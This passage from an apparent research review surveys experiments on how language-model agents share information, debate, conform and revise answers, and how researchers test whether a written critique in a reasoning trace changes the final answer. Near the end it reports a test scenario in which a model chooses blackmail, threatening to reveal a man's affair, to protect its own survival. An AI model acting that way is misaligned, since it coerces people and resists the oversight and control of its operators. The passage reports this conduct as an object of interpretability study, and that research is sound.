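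The count of "withholding" includes some ordinary changes of mind. It covers every round in which an agent posts the majority's answer after privately giving a different one in the previous round, even if the agent has just read a convincing new fact. In most such rounds with reasoning models, the visible evidence supported the majority's answer, and the agent's new private answer matched it.

γ also does not measure how much dissent helps. When the researchers shuffled the amount of dissent across the logs, they found that reconsideration rose in proportion to dissent in only a minority of settings. GPT-4o-mini's private answers changed even when no dissent was visible. The threshold model also does not represent facts, and it underestimated how often groups recovered from a wrong majority. Those recoveries happened when private clues reached the group. The threshold is therefore a useful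 summary of how agents influence one another, but it leaves out the sharing of private information, which hidden profiles are meant to test.

The voices in a single trace have no clear counterpart to c, because there is no separate private answer to compare with the text. Internalization has a closer counterpart, though only by analogy. A model that writes down an answer and then treats it as settled resembles an agent that comes to accept what it has posted.

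### Reasoning models share what supports them

Reasoning did not protect agents from the majority. On the hiring task, Mansuri and colleagues ran six models with reasoning on and with it off (or at its lowest setting, for one model whose reasoning can't be turned off). Turning reasoning off increased the gain from discussion in all six. Net correction also rose, and internalization fell or stayed the same.

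This is some evidence against the idea that an argument inside each agent's trace will lead the group to use neglected evidence. Groups of agents with reasoning gained less, even though each agent had more room to question the majority before answering. However, the analysis does not show whether those traces contained any disagreement, and an agent cannot discover a fact that only another agent holds by arguing with itself.

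The agents' choice of which facts to disclose explains part of the result. In the hiring task, all five agents read the same four findings, one for the stronger candidate and three for the weaker. In the simplest version, each agent also holds two private findings for the stronger candidate and one for the weaker. Each agent therefore has three findings for the stronger candidate and four for the weaker, and prefers the weaker, although the group as a whole has eleven for the stronger and eight for the weaker.

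An agent can disclose one private finding per round. If everyone discloses a finding for the stronger candidate, each agent sees seven findings for that candidate and four for the weaker one after one round, and the group should switch. If everyone instead discloses the equally true finding that supports their current choice, each agent sees three findings for the stronger candidate and eight for the weaker one, and becomes more confident in the wrong candidate.

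Reasoning models leaned towards the second pattern, mainly disclosing evidence for their own answer and withholding evidence that pointed to the right one. Stasser and Titus expected much the same of people, who tend to argue for what they already prefer. GPT-4o-mini, which does not reason before answering, more often disclosed enough evidence for the group to find the right answer, but was worse at using it. A group's accuracy was roughly the rate at which it disclosed enough evidence multiplied by the rate at which it then answered correctly. GPT-4o-mini gained more from discussion than the reasoning models did, despite being a weaker model.

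A single trace that lists only reasons for the model's first answer would show a similar bias, but the consequences should be milder because the unused facts remain in the prompt.

### Extra weight for widely held facts

The findings so far concern facts that agents fail to pass on, but Imel and colleagues also studied what happens when one model receives all the facts. They wrote 60 decision problems, each with twelve facts. Five support the right option, three favour a wrong one (the decoy), and four are irrelevant. If each relevant fact counts equally, the right option scores 2 and the others 0. They then varied whether all four members of an imaginary group held a given set of facts or only one member held each fact, while keeping the wording the same.

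One model read all twelve facts in a single prompt and made the decision. Each line began with a tag naming the members who had stated that fact. In the classic hidden profile, each fact favoring the decoy was tagged with four names, and each fact supporting the correct option with one. The table shows the share of correct decisions in that arrangement.

| Deciding model | With tags | Without tags |
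|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 54% | 69% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 56% | 69% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 73% | 97% |

The facts and their order were the same in both columns. Shuffling the tags among the facts, instead of removing them, raised accuracy by about 13 points in both Qwen and Llama, so the presence of tags alone does not explain the errors. The models seem to have given more weight to facts that more people supposedly knew. When the supporting facts were widely held and the decoy's facts were private, removing the tags lowered Qwen's accuracy by about 11 points.

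In human groups, psychologists call this the common-knowledge effect, in which information held by more members has more influence on the group's judgment. Discussion cannot explain the effect here, because the deciding model already had every fact in its context. Of the results in these experiments, this one comes closest to showing that a pooling bias can persist within a single model.

It isn't necessarily irrational, because four independent witnesses are better than one and the prompt did not tell the model that the experimenters had assigned the facts. The test also provides little direct evidence about simulated dissent. Voices in an ordinary reasoning trace don't come with lists of names. The two small models are not reasoning models, and DeepSeek ran with its thinking switched off. All three had to keep their written reasoning to five sentences, and the effect might be smaller in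 a model that can think at length.

Still, the result makes it more plausible that voices repeating one another's facts would distort a model's answer. An experiment would have to test whether the effect seen with tags also occurs with repetition.

### Newer models and different protocols

The 30.1% average comes from models that are no longer current. Later studies suggest that the protocol matters at least as much as the model. The following scores all come from DeepSeek's V4 Flash models on HiddenBench.

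| Study and protocol | Group accuracy |
|---|---|
| Imel and colleagues, two rounds of free discussion (V4.1) | 24.6% |
| Babu and colleagues, fixed turns (V4) | 38.4% |
| Ruan and colleagues, ordinary prompt (V4) | 71.5% |
| Ruan and colleagues, prompt to consider the other agents' minds (V4) | 79.2% |
| Babu and colleagues, discussion steered by fixed rules (V4) | 95.6% |

The two middle rows come from *BASIS* (Ruan, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which studies whether agents take account of what others believe. Asking agents to consider one another's mental states also raised Qwen3.8-27B's score from 67.4% to 75.3%. The instruction may work by reminding each agent that the others lack some of its information, which Li and colleagues had left agents to work out. Mansuri and colleagues told agents this outright in their version of HiddenBench and found large gains from discussion.

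The studies differ in too many ways to rank the protocols by these figures, but they show that newer models can pool split facts well under some conditions and fail badly under others. In Babu and colleagues' comparison, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the larger model, scored only 43.1% with fixed turns, although it reached 95.4% when it had all the facts. None of these HiddenBench results comes from the strongest models of late 2026.

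### One model with all the facts

A lone reasoning model has all the facts, like the full-profile agent, so its benchmark is that agent's 80.7% average rather than the 30.1% average for groups whose facts were split among agents. The 50.6-point difference is the accuracy lost by splitting the facts, which internal dissent cannot recover.

On average, 19.3% of full-profile answers were wrong, so internal dissent could add at most 19.3 percentage points to accuracy on these tasks. Full-profile accuracy ranged from 43.5% to 98.1% across models. Surfacing neglected facts could therefore, in principle, add up to 56.5 points for the weakest model, but at most 1.9 for Gemini-2.5-Pro.

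Only some of these errors are likely to involve neglected facts. In others, the model may have mentioned the right facts without combining them. Some tasks may also have debatable answers, since GPT-4.1 wrote most of them and was also used to test whether they were solvable. Accuracy alone does not distinguish these cases. In Babu and colleagues' results for the Qwen3 family, full-profile accuracy rose from 36% in the smallest model to 83% in the largest, so many of the errors, whatever their causes, disappear in the larger models.

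One of Imel and colleagues' comparisons suggests that misleading facts are a cause. On HiddenBench, Qwen2.5-7B chose correctly about 70% of the time when it read every fact and 91% when it read only the private ones. Llama-3.1-8B went from about 62% to 90%. Both prompts contained the private facts that ruled out the wrong options, so adding the shared facts must have drawn the models away from the private ones. The tags may have contributed, since the shared facts carried more names. A shorter list is also an easier problem.

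Babu and colleagues found that steered discussion did as well as or better than the full-profile condition in 11 of their 12 models, by 13 points on average. They suggest that receiving the evidence in stages, with disagreements made explicit, can help models integrate it better than reading everything at once. If so, a model that brings up facts one at a time in its reasoning trace might benefit similarly. But the full-profile agents answered without discussion, so they had less opportunity to compute. The two conditions may also cover different tasks, because the printed scores for steered discussion fit a denominator of 45, while most of those for full information fit a denominator of 195, or three runs of all 65 tasks.

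Chu and Shen tested the effect of extra computation more directly. They gave Qwen3.5-27B a complete table of 1,024 yes-or-no entries in a compressed code and asked for one of them. It answered 22 of 25 questions correctly with up to 4,096 tokens for reasoning, and all 25 with up to 32,768. Both runs used the same prompts, which included the table and contained no instruction for the model to argue with itself.

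## Debate experiments that compare stated disagreement with change of position

The voices in a reasoning trace have no private facts, unlike the agents in the hidden-profile experiments. They are most like the agents in a debate where several copies of one model read the same prompt. *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* (2026) describes how a single model can simulate such a group in one long conversation, because the agents differ only in their instructions, tools and place in the procedure.

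Debate only partly resembles simulated dissent in a single reasoning trace. Debaters write their first answers separately, so their starting points can differ by chance alone, and they can vote at the end. A voice in a trace continues the existing text, including any answer the model has already written. Debaters also read an objection as a message from someone else, whereas a model reads an objection in its own trace as its own words. Applying debate results to a single trace is therefore still an inference, though a smaller one than applying results from groups whose members hold different facts.

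### Disagreement about opinions

In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, Chen Qian measured models' stated agreement separately from changes in their answers. Committees of two or three models discussed 50 questions from international opinion surveys, such as whether a university education matters more for a boy than for a girl. Some committees consisted of copies of one model, and others mixed different models from one or several developers.

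Each member first chose an answer to the survey question and wrote a paragraph defending it. The members then took turns replying to one another. With each reply, a member reported how much it agreed with the message it was answering and gave its current answer. The other members saw only the reply. On some turns Qian told the member to be friendly and look for common ground, on others to be hostile and test the other's position, and on the rest Qian gave no instruction about tone.

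| What Qian measured | Result |
|---|---|
| Agreement that members reported | Strong agreement in 70.7–96.3% of replies under friendly instructions and 9.5–19.3% under hostile ones |
| Agreement in the text of the reply, as rated by an outside model | Matched the members' own reports in 81.8–92.2% of replies |
| Changes of answer from one turn to the next | 4.1–5.2% |
| Probability of the answer a member already held, after the other member pushed back | Rose by 3.0 points in one model and fell by 1.3 in another |
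| Final answer compared with the first | The same in 92.2–96.6% of comparisons |

The tone instruction changed what the members wrote, and the outside model could detect the difference. But the figures for changed answers combine all three tones, so they don't directly show how hostility affected the answers.

In a separate experiment, Qian took 300 points in existing two-member debates and secretly told one member to oppose the other's central conclusion. The other member then expressed mild disagreement in 76.0% of replies, up from 25.7% in the original debates, but changed its answer in 7.7% of cases, compared with 6.4% originally. One model, Qwen3.8-27B, did agree less with its earlier reasons. Its expected rating of its own earlier paragraph, on a seven-point agreement scale, was 5.54 after the forced objection, 6.26 after the original reply, and 6.76 after neutral filler of similar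 length.

Opinion questions have no right answer, so keeping an answer is not a failure, and the study can't show whether debate makes models more accurate. Some members also had no reason to change their answers. In one exchange about university education, both members had completely rejected the claim. One, under hostile instructions, agreed with the other's conclusion but attacked two of the reasons for it. The other member conceded both points and rightly kept its answer.

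Members did change their answers when an argument persuaded them. When one member pushed back and the other then reported strong agreement, the second switched every time in committees from a single developer and 55% of the time in mixed ones, though there were only 16 to 20 such turns per type of committee. In one of these exchanges, a member switched after its partner pointed out how people ordinarily read the survey question. The member that switched had left this consideration out of its own reasoning, although a model trained on so much human writing could probably have thought of it alone. An internal objection would have to surface omitted considerations in the same way, which rarely happened in these debates.

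Another of Qian's measurements suggests why. When Qwen3.8-27B was given only the question and had to reply immediately, it assigned a 45.9% probability to the answer it had chosen in its initial statement. Once that statement was in its context, the probability was 93.0%. For Inkling, a model from another developer, the figure rose from 77.7% to 98.7%. Stating an answer had a much larger effect than anything the other members said afterwards. Stating an answer within a reasoning trace could have the same effect.

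### Being asked again

A debater may change its answer for reasons unrelated to the other debaters. Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, had five copies of GPT-4o answer 4,900 multiple-choice exam questions. The copies disagreed on about a fifth of the questions. For nearly all of these, each copy answered again under three conditions, starting from the same first answer each time: reconsidering alone, seeing the other copies' answers, and seeing both their answers and their reasoning.

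| Second round | Copies that changed their answer | Accuracy of individual copies | Accuracy of majority vote | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | n/a | 36.9% | 76.2% | 3,500 |
| Reconsidering alone | 37.0% | 42.2% | 77.4% | 4,469 |
| Seeing the others' answers | 46.9% | 44.5% | 77.2% | 4,522 |
| Seeing answers and reasoning | 50.6% | 45.9% | 77.4% | 7,019 |

The second and third columns cover only questions on which the copies disagreed, and the last two cover all 4,900 questions. Half of the answers changed with debate, but more than a third changed without it in the solitary condition, so not all of the changes can be credited to debate.

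Reconsidering alone also made the copies more accurate. It corrected 727 wrong answers and made 452 right ones wrong, a net gain of 275 out of 5,200, or 5.3 percentage points. Reading the others' reasoning raised the copies' accuracy by another 3.7 points. But it corrected 107 group answers and made another 107 wrong, so the majority vote did not improve further. When a copy abandons its mistake to join a correct majority, individual accuracy rises but the group's decision stays the same. Full debate used 57% more tokens than solitary reconsideration and reached the same majority-vote accuracy.

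Even when a model works alone, how often it changes its answers depends on the wording of the request. Hao and colleagues found that 8.8% of a model's answers to a set of graduate-level science questions changed when they asked again, and 16.7% changed when they told it to reconsider. A phrase such as "Wait, let me reconsider" in a reasoning trace might likewise make a change more likely without adding any reason for it.

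Hao and colleagues also tested whether text needs relevant content to be persuasive. They chose 500 cases where GPT-4o seemed prone to adopting a wrong answer, and in each case showed a model a wrong answer from one supposed peer. The peer either asserted that the answer was correct, added general text that did not help solve the question, or gave a plausible but mistaken argument about the question.

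| Model that read the message | Bare assertion | General text | Plausible wrong argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 64.8% | 78.2% | 87.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 23.8% | 11.8% | 37.2% |
| Qwen3-Plus | 37.8% | 36.4% | 54.4% |

The percentages show how often the model adopted the wrong answer. Empty text that looked like reasoning raised this rate for GPT-4o, lowered it for DeepSeek, and left it about the same for Qwen. A specific argument misled all three more often than the empty text did. The messages differed in length, so their content may not account for the whole effect. Still, an invented objection seems more likely to mislead a model if it addresses the question than if it is padding.

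In *The Cost of Consensus* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026), teams of ten copies of a small model worked on difficult mathematics and science questions for three rounds and then voted. In the debate condition, each copy read the other nine copies' answers and shortened reasoning. In the solitary condition, it saw only its own previous answer. In the third condition, a control for debate, it read reasoning about unrelated problems.

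| Model and questions | Debate | Unrelated reasoning | Solitary revision | Tokens per problem, debate vs solitary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 58.8% | 63.2% | 61.0% | 18,240 vs 5,396 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, science | 60.7% | 65.0% | 66.7% | 17,401 vs 6,170 |
| Ministral-3-8B, mathematics | 20.7% | 31.3% | 48.3% | 23,816 vs 10,707 |
| Ministral-3-8B, science | 62.0% | 65.3% | 65.3% | 28,631 vs 12,831 |
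| Llama-3.1-8B, mathematics | 39.3% | 40.3% | 41.0% | 17,809 vs 5,335 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, science | 45.0% | 43.7% | 47.7% | 18,723 vs 7,009 |

Revising alone worked better than debate in all six comparisons, though chance could explain the differences in the two Llama comparisons. On the mathematics problems, Qwen did better after reading solutions to unrelated problems than after reading its peers' attempts at the problem it was solving. Bertalanič and Fortuna caution that the unrelated solutions may have contained useful arithmetic steps.

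A single copy of Qwen answering once got 25.6% of the mathematics problems right, and debate scored 33 points higher. Ten copies that revised alone and then voted did slightly better than debate, so a gain of this size does not require debate.

On mathematics problems, the team of Ministral copies often failed to adopt a right answer that one of them had produced. At least one copy produced the right answer to 53.0% of the problems, but the team voted for the right answer on 20.7%. Copies that were right gave up their answer 70% of the time after reading their peers' responses.

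The models were small, and their exchanges were short. On the mathematics problems, each reply was limited to 350 tokens, and each copy saw at most 140 tokens of another copy's reasoning. The experiment is therefore better evidence about brief exchanges than about a reasoning trace that runs to thousands of tokens.

### Debates and sealed monologues

In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, Jang, Min and colleagues (2026) gave agents the profiles of fictional Korean citizens and had them discuss policy questions in groups of six, with three agents starting on each side. Over three rounds, 35–50% of the agents changed sides. In a "sealed monologue" version, the same agents spoke as often but saw only their own earlier turns.

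The two versions ended with almost the same balance of opinion, differing on average by less than half an agent per group in five of the six models. Asking the survey question again without any speeches changed 16% of answers in the main model, so writing seems to have caused much of the movement. Hearing others still had a small effect within individual groups, about 0.3 agents beyond the variation between repeated runs.

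On six of seven questions, groups of agents reached roughly the same final position whether all, half or none of their members began on a given side. The agents may just have drifted towards the model's default opinion. The same could be happening when a voice in a reasoning trace talks the model out of its first view, so a change of mind in either setting is not a sign that the model thought of something important.

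This was not apparent from the transcripts. When two other language models graded the speeches, the monologues scored at least as well as the real debates for justification, respect and concern for the common good. Groups in which nobody changed sides also scored higher for responding to one another (0.96 out of 1) than groups in which some members did (0.85).

In a further experiment, Jang and colleagues gave agents the same argument against their current position but varied the source it was attributed to. Between 81% and 93% of agents switched when the argument was attributed to their own previous turn. In every model, fewer switched when it was attributed to another participant than when no source was given. All six models ran with reasoning switched off, and a label in a prompt is not the same as text a model has just written. But if models give extra weight to their own words, debates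 among separate agents could underestimate how strongly an internal objection affects the answer. This stronger effect would increase both the benefit of a sound objection and the harm from an invented one.

### Agreement in replayed human groups

Shao (2026), in *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, compared simulated groups with the real ones they imitated, 100 online groups that had discussed the Wason card selection task. In this puzzle, the solver has to say which cards to turn over to test a rule. For example, four cards might show E, K, 4 and 7, and the rule might be that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. The right choice is E and 7, because only a vowel paired with an odd number could break the rule.

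Shao replaced each participant with an agent that started from that person's pre-discussion answer. All the agents ran on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, in either chat or reasoning mode. About a fifth of the real participants never posted a message, whereas the agents almost always did, so the fairest comparison uses the 45 human groups in which everyone posted. All members ended with the same answer in 51.1% of these groups, compared with 85.2% of the chat groups and 95.6% of the reasoning groups. Shao chose this comparison after seeing the data, but a second one, based on the answers people actually submitted in 98 groups, gave nearly identical gaps.

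Agreement was a poor guide to accuracy. When words such as "maple" and "lantern" replaced the puzzle's familiar letters and numbers, 98.7% of the reasoning groups still agreed unanimously, 74.0% on a wrong answer and 24.7% on the right one. In chat mode, 43.3% of groups agreed on a wrong answer and 36.7% on the right one.

Shao then hid the agents' messages from one another on the original puzzle.

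| Mode | Messages | All members right | All members agree on a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Hidden | 26.3% | 4.7% |
| Chat | Visible | 55.0% | 32.0% |
| Reasoning | Hidden | 91.0% | 0% |
| Reasoning | Visible | 88.3% | 11.7% |

In chat mode, discussion roughly doubled the share of groups that agreed on the right answer but increased agreement on wrong answers almost sevenfold. In reasoning mode, the agents mostly reached the right answer separately, and discussion increased only agreement on wrong answers. Shao didn't repeat this control on the reworded puzzle, so the 74.0% could come from a mistake the agents shared from the start or from one that spread between them.

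Separate agents with reasoning were told to start from different answers, but they ended up unanimous 91% of the time without hearing from one another. Whichever explanation is right, agreement among several voices in one trace should be treated as only weak confirmation.

The evidence covers one puzzle and mainly one model, although Qwen3-14B also agreed more often than people did. Shao found, in contrast, that agents held on to their assigned opinions more firmly than people did on a question without a right answer, the ethics of using AI in hiring, but that comparison involved only five groups.

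### Debates that improved accuracy

Debate often improves on a single answer. Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026), in *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, tested 23 open models on 100 questions of each kind. Three copies of a model debated for three rounds, producing nine responses, so the fair comparison was a majority vote over nine independent answers.

| Questions | One answer | Debate | Vote over nine answers | Debate with personas |
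|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 87.9% | 91.2% | 91.0% | 88.5% |
| Academic subjects | 69.9% | 76.5% | 76.8% | 75.2% |
| Common sense | 72.6% | 78.3% | 80.6% | 73.9% |

Debate beat a single answer by 3 to 7 points but did no better than the vote, as the "Debate or Vote" theorem would predict. It also used 3.4 times as many tokens, because the debaters kept rereading one another's responses. Nearly all the improvement came from the first exchange. In ten mixed teams, accuracy rose from 84.6% to 87.2% in the second round and then stayed flat through the fifth.

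More answers changed from wrong to right than from right to wrong. Teams of different models overturned 63.7% of wrong first-round majorities, compared with 42.9% for teams of copies of one model. But a vote over independent answers from the same mix of models was about one point more accurate than the debate.

Ferreira and colleagues also found that some debates had exceeded the limit on text length without any warning. Fixing this brought debate from 1.8 points behind the vote to level with it, so earlier studies that didn't check for the problem may have underestimated debate.

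In a few comparisons, debate outperformed voting. *MADIAVE* (2025) had GPT-4o infer product attributes that listings only implied. For home products, two agents debating for five rounds were right 85.8% of the time, compared with 83.2% for a vote over ten separate answers. Both methods used ten calls to the model, but the debaters' calls contained more text. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026) found that debate had a slight average advantage, with many wins and losses that largely cancelled out.

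The effect of debate depends on both the task and the team. Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, compared votes before and after debate. A team of GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B improved from 57.8% to 63.4% on academic questions and from 86.8% to 90.2% on school mathematics, but fell from 66.6% to 65.4% on common-sense questions. All ten teams tested did worse on the common-sense questions after debate.

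The available space matters too. Nguyen, Gupta and Le (2026), in *Think More or Read More?*, assume that an agent's reading and thinking share one window of W tokens. If the question takes q tokens, each message m and the fixed instructions c, then an agent in a group of n has

g = W − q − (n − 1)m − c

tokens left for thinking. With a window of 2,000 tokens, 250 for the question and instructions together, and 300 per message, an agent working alone has 1,750 tokens and one of five debaters has 550. In 980 comparisons under such limits, voting without discussion did at least as well as debate 93% of the time, and the gap nearly disappeared when the window was large. Nguyen and colleagues note that a study by Wunderlich and colleagues (2026) reached the opposite ordering when each agent had its own context.

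Sharing an objection takes fewer tokens in a trace than in a debate, because the model writes it once and everything that follows can draw on it, whereas each debater needs its own copy of every message. But the objection still takes up tokens that the model could have used to work on the problem. *HCP-MAD* (2026) stops a debate between two agents when they keep swapping answers or when each keeps repeating its own, treating either pattern as a sign that further argument is a waste. Both patterns would be easy to look for in a trace.

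Debate can also spread a correct answer only if some agent has it. In Hao and colleagues' experiment, about half of the agents that were wrong and stayed wrong when they reconsidered alone had no peer with the right answer. When the researchers constructed the answers of four peers themselves, an agent ended up right 5.6% of the time if none of the four was right, 14.0% if one was right and the other three agreed on an error, 61.2% if two were right and 89.2% if three were. In a trace, a correct objection may be similarly unlikely to prevail if the model has already restated its mistake several times.

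Debate helps most clearly when the people or models involved have different information. As Qian notes in reviewing earlier work, Kenton and colleagues (2024) found that debate helped a judge answer questions about an article that only the debaters could read. Results were mixed on tasks without such a gap, which are closer to what happens inside a single reasoning trace.

### Several personas in one context

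Some methods ask one model to stage a debate in a single response, so they resemble simulated dissent more closely. *Unleashing the Emergent Cognitive Synergy in Large Language Models* (2023) introduced one such method, Solo Performance Prompting. The model first names some useful participants. A leading persona then proposes a solution, consults the others and revises it. When asked about the last song on the singer Jay Chou's second album, the model invented a Jay Chou fan as a participant. The fan adds no information that the model lacks, but writing in that role might help the model recall the song.

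*Town Hall Debate Prompting* (2025) makes the disagreement more explicit by having the model write a three-round debate among several personas. The model chooses the personas, often experts in subjects such as logic or probability, and each is encouraged to refute the others' mistakes. Because the prompt guarantees text worded as objections, such text is not evidence that the model found anything wrong.

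Debates between separate agents suggest that personas can lower accuracy. In Ferreira and colleagues' experiments, giving three copies of a model almost identical personas lowered accuracy by 4.3 points on school mathematics, 4.2 on academic subjects and 7.3 on common sense. More varied personas recovered part of the loss, but they did not make the agents' first answers more varied. The personas changed how the agents wrote without giving them different views to debate. Less eccentric personas might have done less harm, since these were deliberately odd and included a Zen master who speaks in koans.

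*EnRealWorld* (2026), whose system uses GPT-6.1 Sol to build virtual worlds, comes closest to comparing shared and separate contexts. Instructions for several roles, including testing and independent review, clearly improved the results even when all the roles shared one session. Giving each role its own context led to the best overall score. But that version also limited what each role could see, added a manager to run the discussion, and may have used more tokens, so the benefit of separation alone is unclear.

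Tran and Kiela equalised thinking tokens when they compared one agent with several, but they prompted each debater to think privately and output only a final answer. Each critic therefore received its opponent's answer without the reasoning behind it, and would not have seen a useful fact the opponent had recalled unless that fact was part of the answer. By contrast, personas in a single context can read one another's reasons in full.

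A direct test would run the same personas once in a shared context and once in separate contexts, with the same total number of tokens. No published study seems to have done this. Until someone does, an advantage for separate agents could come from their independent first answers or just from the additional computation.

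## Tests of whether a written critique influenced the answer

Researchers running a debate can hide one agent's messages from another and measure what changes. A single reasoning trace has no separate messages to hide, but researchers can stop it early, rewrite part of it, plant a hint in the prompt, or read the likely answer from the model's internal activity. Most studies using these methods tested all kinds of reasoning steps, not just critiques, so applying their results to dissent often requires a further inference.

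### The effect of a critique

In the train example, the model first works out seven and a half hours, objects, recalls the clock change and ends with six and a half. To measure what the objection did, an experimenter would let the model continue many times from just after it. The experimenter would then put another sentence in its place, one that criticises nothing, and let the model continue many times from there. Let a be the answer at the end of the original trace, s everything before the critique, c the critique and c′ its replacement. The effect of the critique is

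E = P(a | s, c) − P(a | s, c′).

Both probabilities cover everything the model might write afterwards, including later objections.

Suppose a longer trace about the train contains two objections. One comes late and is dramatic: "No, this is all wrong, I have to start again." The model answers six and a half hours 90% of the time when this sentence stays and 91% of the time when another sentence replaces it, so E = 0.90 − 0.91 = −0.01. The other objection comes earlier and is understated: "Though that Sunday is the last one in March." It raises the rate of that answer from 35% to 80%, so E = 0.80 − 0.35 = 0.45. With 100 continuations of each version, the standard errors would be about 0.04 and 0.06, so the second effect would be clearly distinguishable from zero and the first would not.

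E also depends on how much room the answer had to move. Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, gave three small reasoning models hints such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)". On average, a hint multiplied the odds of the suggested answer, p/(1 − p), by about the same factor wherever p started between 0.1 and 0.9. If critiques work in a similar way, the quiet objection multiplied the odds by about 7.4, from 0.54 to 4. The same push on an answer that already had a probability of 0.91 would raise it to 0.99, and E would be only 0.08. A small E is therefore weaker evidence of a performed critique when the answer was already likely. (The dramatic objection fails by this measure too, since it slightly lowered the odds.)

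A large *E* doesn't mean that the critique helped, because the answer at the end of the trace may be wrong. Measuring whether it helped requires setting *a* to the correct answer instead. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, therefore measure what drove the model's actual behaviour separately from what made it accurate.

### Stopping the trace and forcing an answer

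The test that takes the least effort is early answering, which *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (Jia and Mu, 2026) traces to work by Lanham and colleagues in 2023. An experimenter cuts the trace just before the critique, adds a phrase such as "The final result is", and records the probability of each answer, then repeats this just after the critique. If the model already answers "six and a half hours" before it objects, the objection did not produce that answer.

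Batra and colleagues used a test of this kind when they forced answers from models working alone, as mentioned earlier. They also forced answers from debaters that had just read one another's messages but had not yet written any new reasoning. The table shows how often the forced answer already matched the new one when a model later changed its answer.

| Model | Debate | Solitary reflection |
|---|---|---|
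| Qwen3.5-9B | 65.4% | 22.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 52.4% | 35.4% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 48.5% | 12.6% |

Much of what the debaters wrote after reading their peers therefore seems to have justified a choice instead of producing it. Solitary reflection is closer to what happens in a single trace. Its low figures are some of the better evidence that a model's own written reasoning can change its answer, but they don't show that objections caused the change.

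An answer that already matched was also not necessarily settled. When the experimenters inserted reasoning that Qwen had written about a different question, the gap between debate and reflection shrank from 43.0 points to 4.6, while neutral filler of the same length did not shrink it. A choice that irrelevant reasoning can change was probably not very firm. Debaters may also have matched by luck more often, because the answers they had just read narrowed down the likely alternatives.

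Forced answers can miss the influence of an objection, because the objection may start a line of work that changes the answer only later. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) describes a case in which a 14-billion-parameter model derived from DeepSeek-R1 had to say how many digits the base-16 number 66666 has in binary. The model reasoned that five digits at four bits each make 20. In sentence 12 it decided to recheck this, and in sentence 13 it began to convert the number to decimal. The conversion led it to the right answer, which is 19 because the leading 6 is 110 in binary and needs only three bits.

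When Bogdan and colleagues let the model continue freely from each sentence, its accuracy declined from sentence 6 to sentence 12 and then rose sharply at sentence 13. Forcing an answer at sentence 13 did not reveal this rise, because the model had not yet done the conversion. Deciding to recheck did not by itself restore accuracy, which recovered only once the model had chosen another method.

### Replacing a step and resampling the rest

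The second test lets the model continue freely, and it comes closest to measuring E. Bogdan and colleagues chose ten mathematics problems that the model solved between 25% and 75% of the time, and took one correct and one incorrect trace for each. For each sentence in a trace, they generated 100 continuations with the sentence and 100 in which the model replaced it. They kept only the replacements that differed in meaning from the original sentence.

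Sentences that set out a plan or expressed uncertainty, including those that backtracked, changed the final answers more than sentences that recalled facts or calculated. The forced-answer measure had ranked calculations highest. The two measures probably differ because a calculation often carries out what an earlier sentence has already determined. These results are direct evidence that some critiques influence answers, but they come from 20 traces of one model, on problems it could easily have got right or wrong. They also show how much the spread of answers shifted, but not whether it shifted towards the correct answer.

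An example from Du and colleagues shows how hard it is to tell from a critique's wording whether it influenced the answer. While solving a geometry problem, a model wrote "Alternatively, maybe I made an error in the problem setup" and much later "maybe my error is in the coordinate assignment for point A". The first objection had no effect on the probability of the model's final answer, which was correct. The second uncovered a sign error and raised that probability from about 52% to 94%. It may have worked because it named a particular place to look, but one example isn't enough to show that this is generally true.

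Few steps had large effects. Du and colleagues called a step consequential if they could be confident that it changed the probability by more than 10 percentage points. In mathematics solutions by Qwen3-1.7B, 1.8% of steps were consequential with thinking mode off, and an even smaller share with it on. In correct solutions written with thinking off, expressions of uncertainty and self-checks were consequential more often than other types of step, although there were few of either.

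They also trained other models to identify consequential steps from the text. Among the 0.5% of steps that these models ranked highest, 55–60% were consequential in traces that ended with a wrong answer, but only 8–16% were in traces that ended with a right one. Counting objections, as Kim and colleagues did, is therefore a poor measure of influence, especially in successful traces.

The rarity may partly come from the comparison Du and colleagues chose. They compared each step with the average of everything the model might have written at that point, including the same objection. If the model would have raised that objection in a share r of cases, and it works equally well each time, their measure equals (1 − r)E. For example, if the model would have raised the quiet train objection 80% of the time, their measure would be 0.2 × 0.45 = 0.09, just under the threshold, even though the objection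 more than doubled the probability of the answer. The objections a model raises most consistently could therefore look unimportant.

### When a deleted critique comes back

A model may also rebuild a deleted point later in the trace. In the train example, suppose the replacement removes the remark about the last Sunday in March, but 40% of continuations bring up the clocks later. If those continuations end with six and a half hours 80% of the time and the others do so 5% of the time, the overall probability is

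0.4 × 0.80 + 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.35.

That gives the E of 0.45 from before, which measures the effect of the sentence. The effect of its content, the clock change, is larger. The answer has a probability of 0.80 when the trace mentions the clock change and 0.05 when it never does, a difference of 0.75.

In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) measure the second quantity. Whenever the deleted content reappears, they resample again from that point, and they count how many attempts it takes to remove the content for good. They then compare the outcomes of traces that never mention it with those of traces that do. One weakness is that traces without the content may be unusual in other ways. A trace that never mentions the clocks, even after repeated resampling, may take a different approach to the whole problem.

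Macar and colleagues applied the method to a test scenario in which a model can protect itself by threatening to reveal a man's affair. Removing the sentences in which the model said its own survival came first hardly changed how often it chose blackmail, even though they looked like its motive. These sentences disappeared after about one to four attempts to remove them. Sentences in which the model planned the threat were harder to remove and had much more influence. A critique could likewise seem decisive while a plainer sentence nearby has more influence on the answer.

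### Replacements the model would not have written

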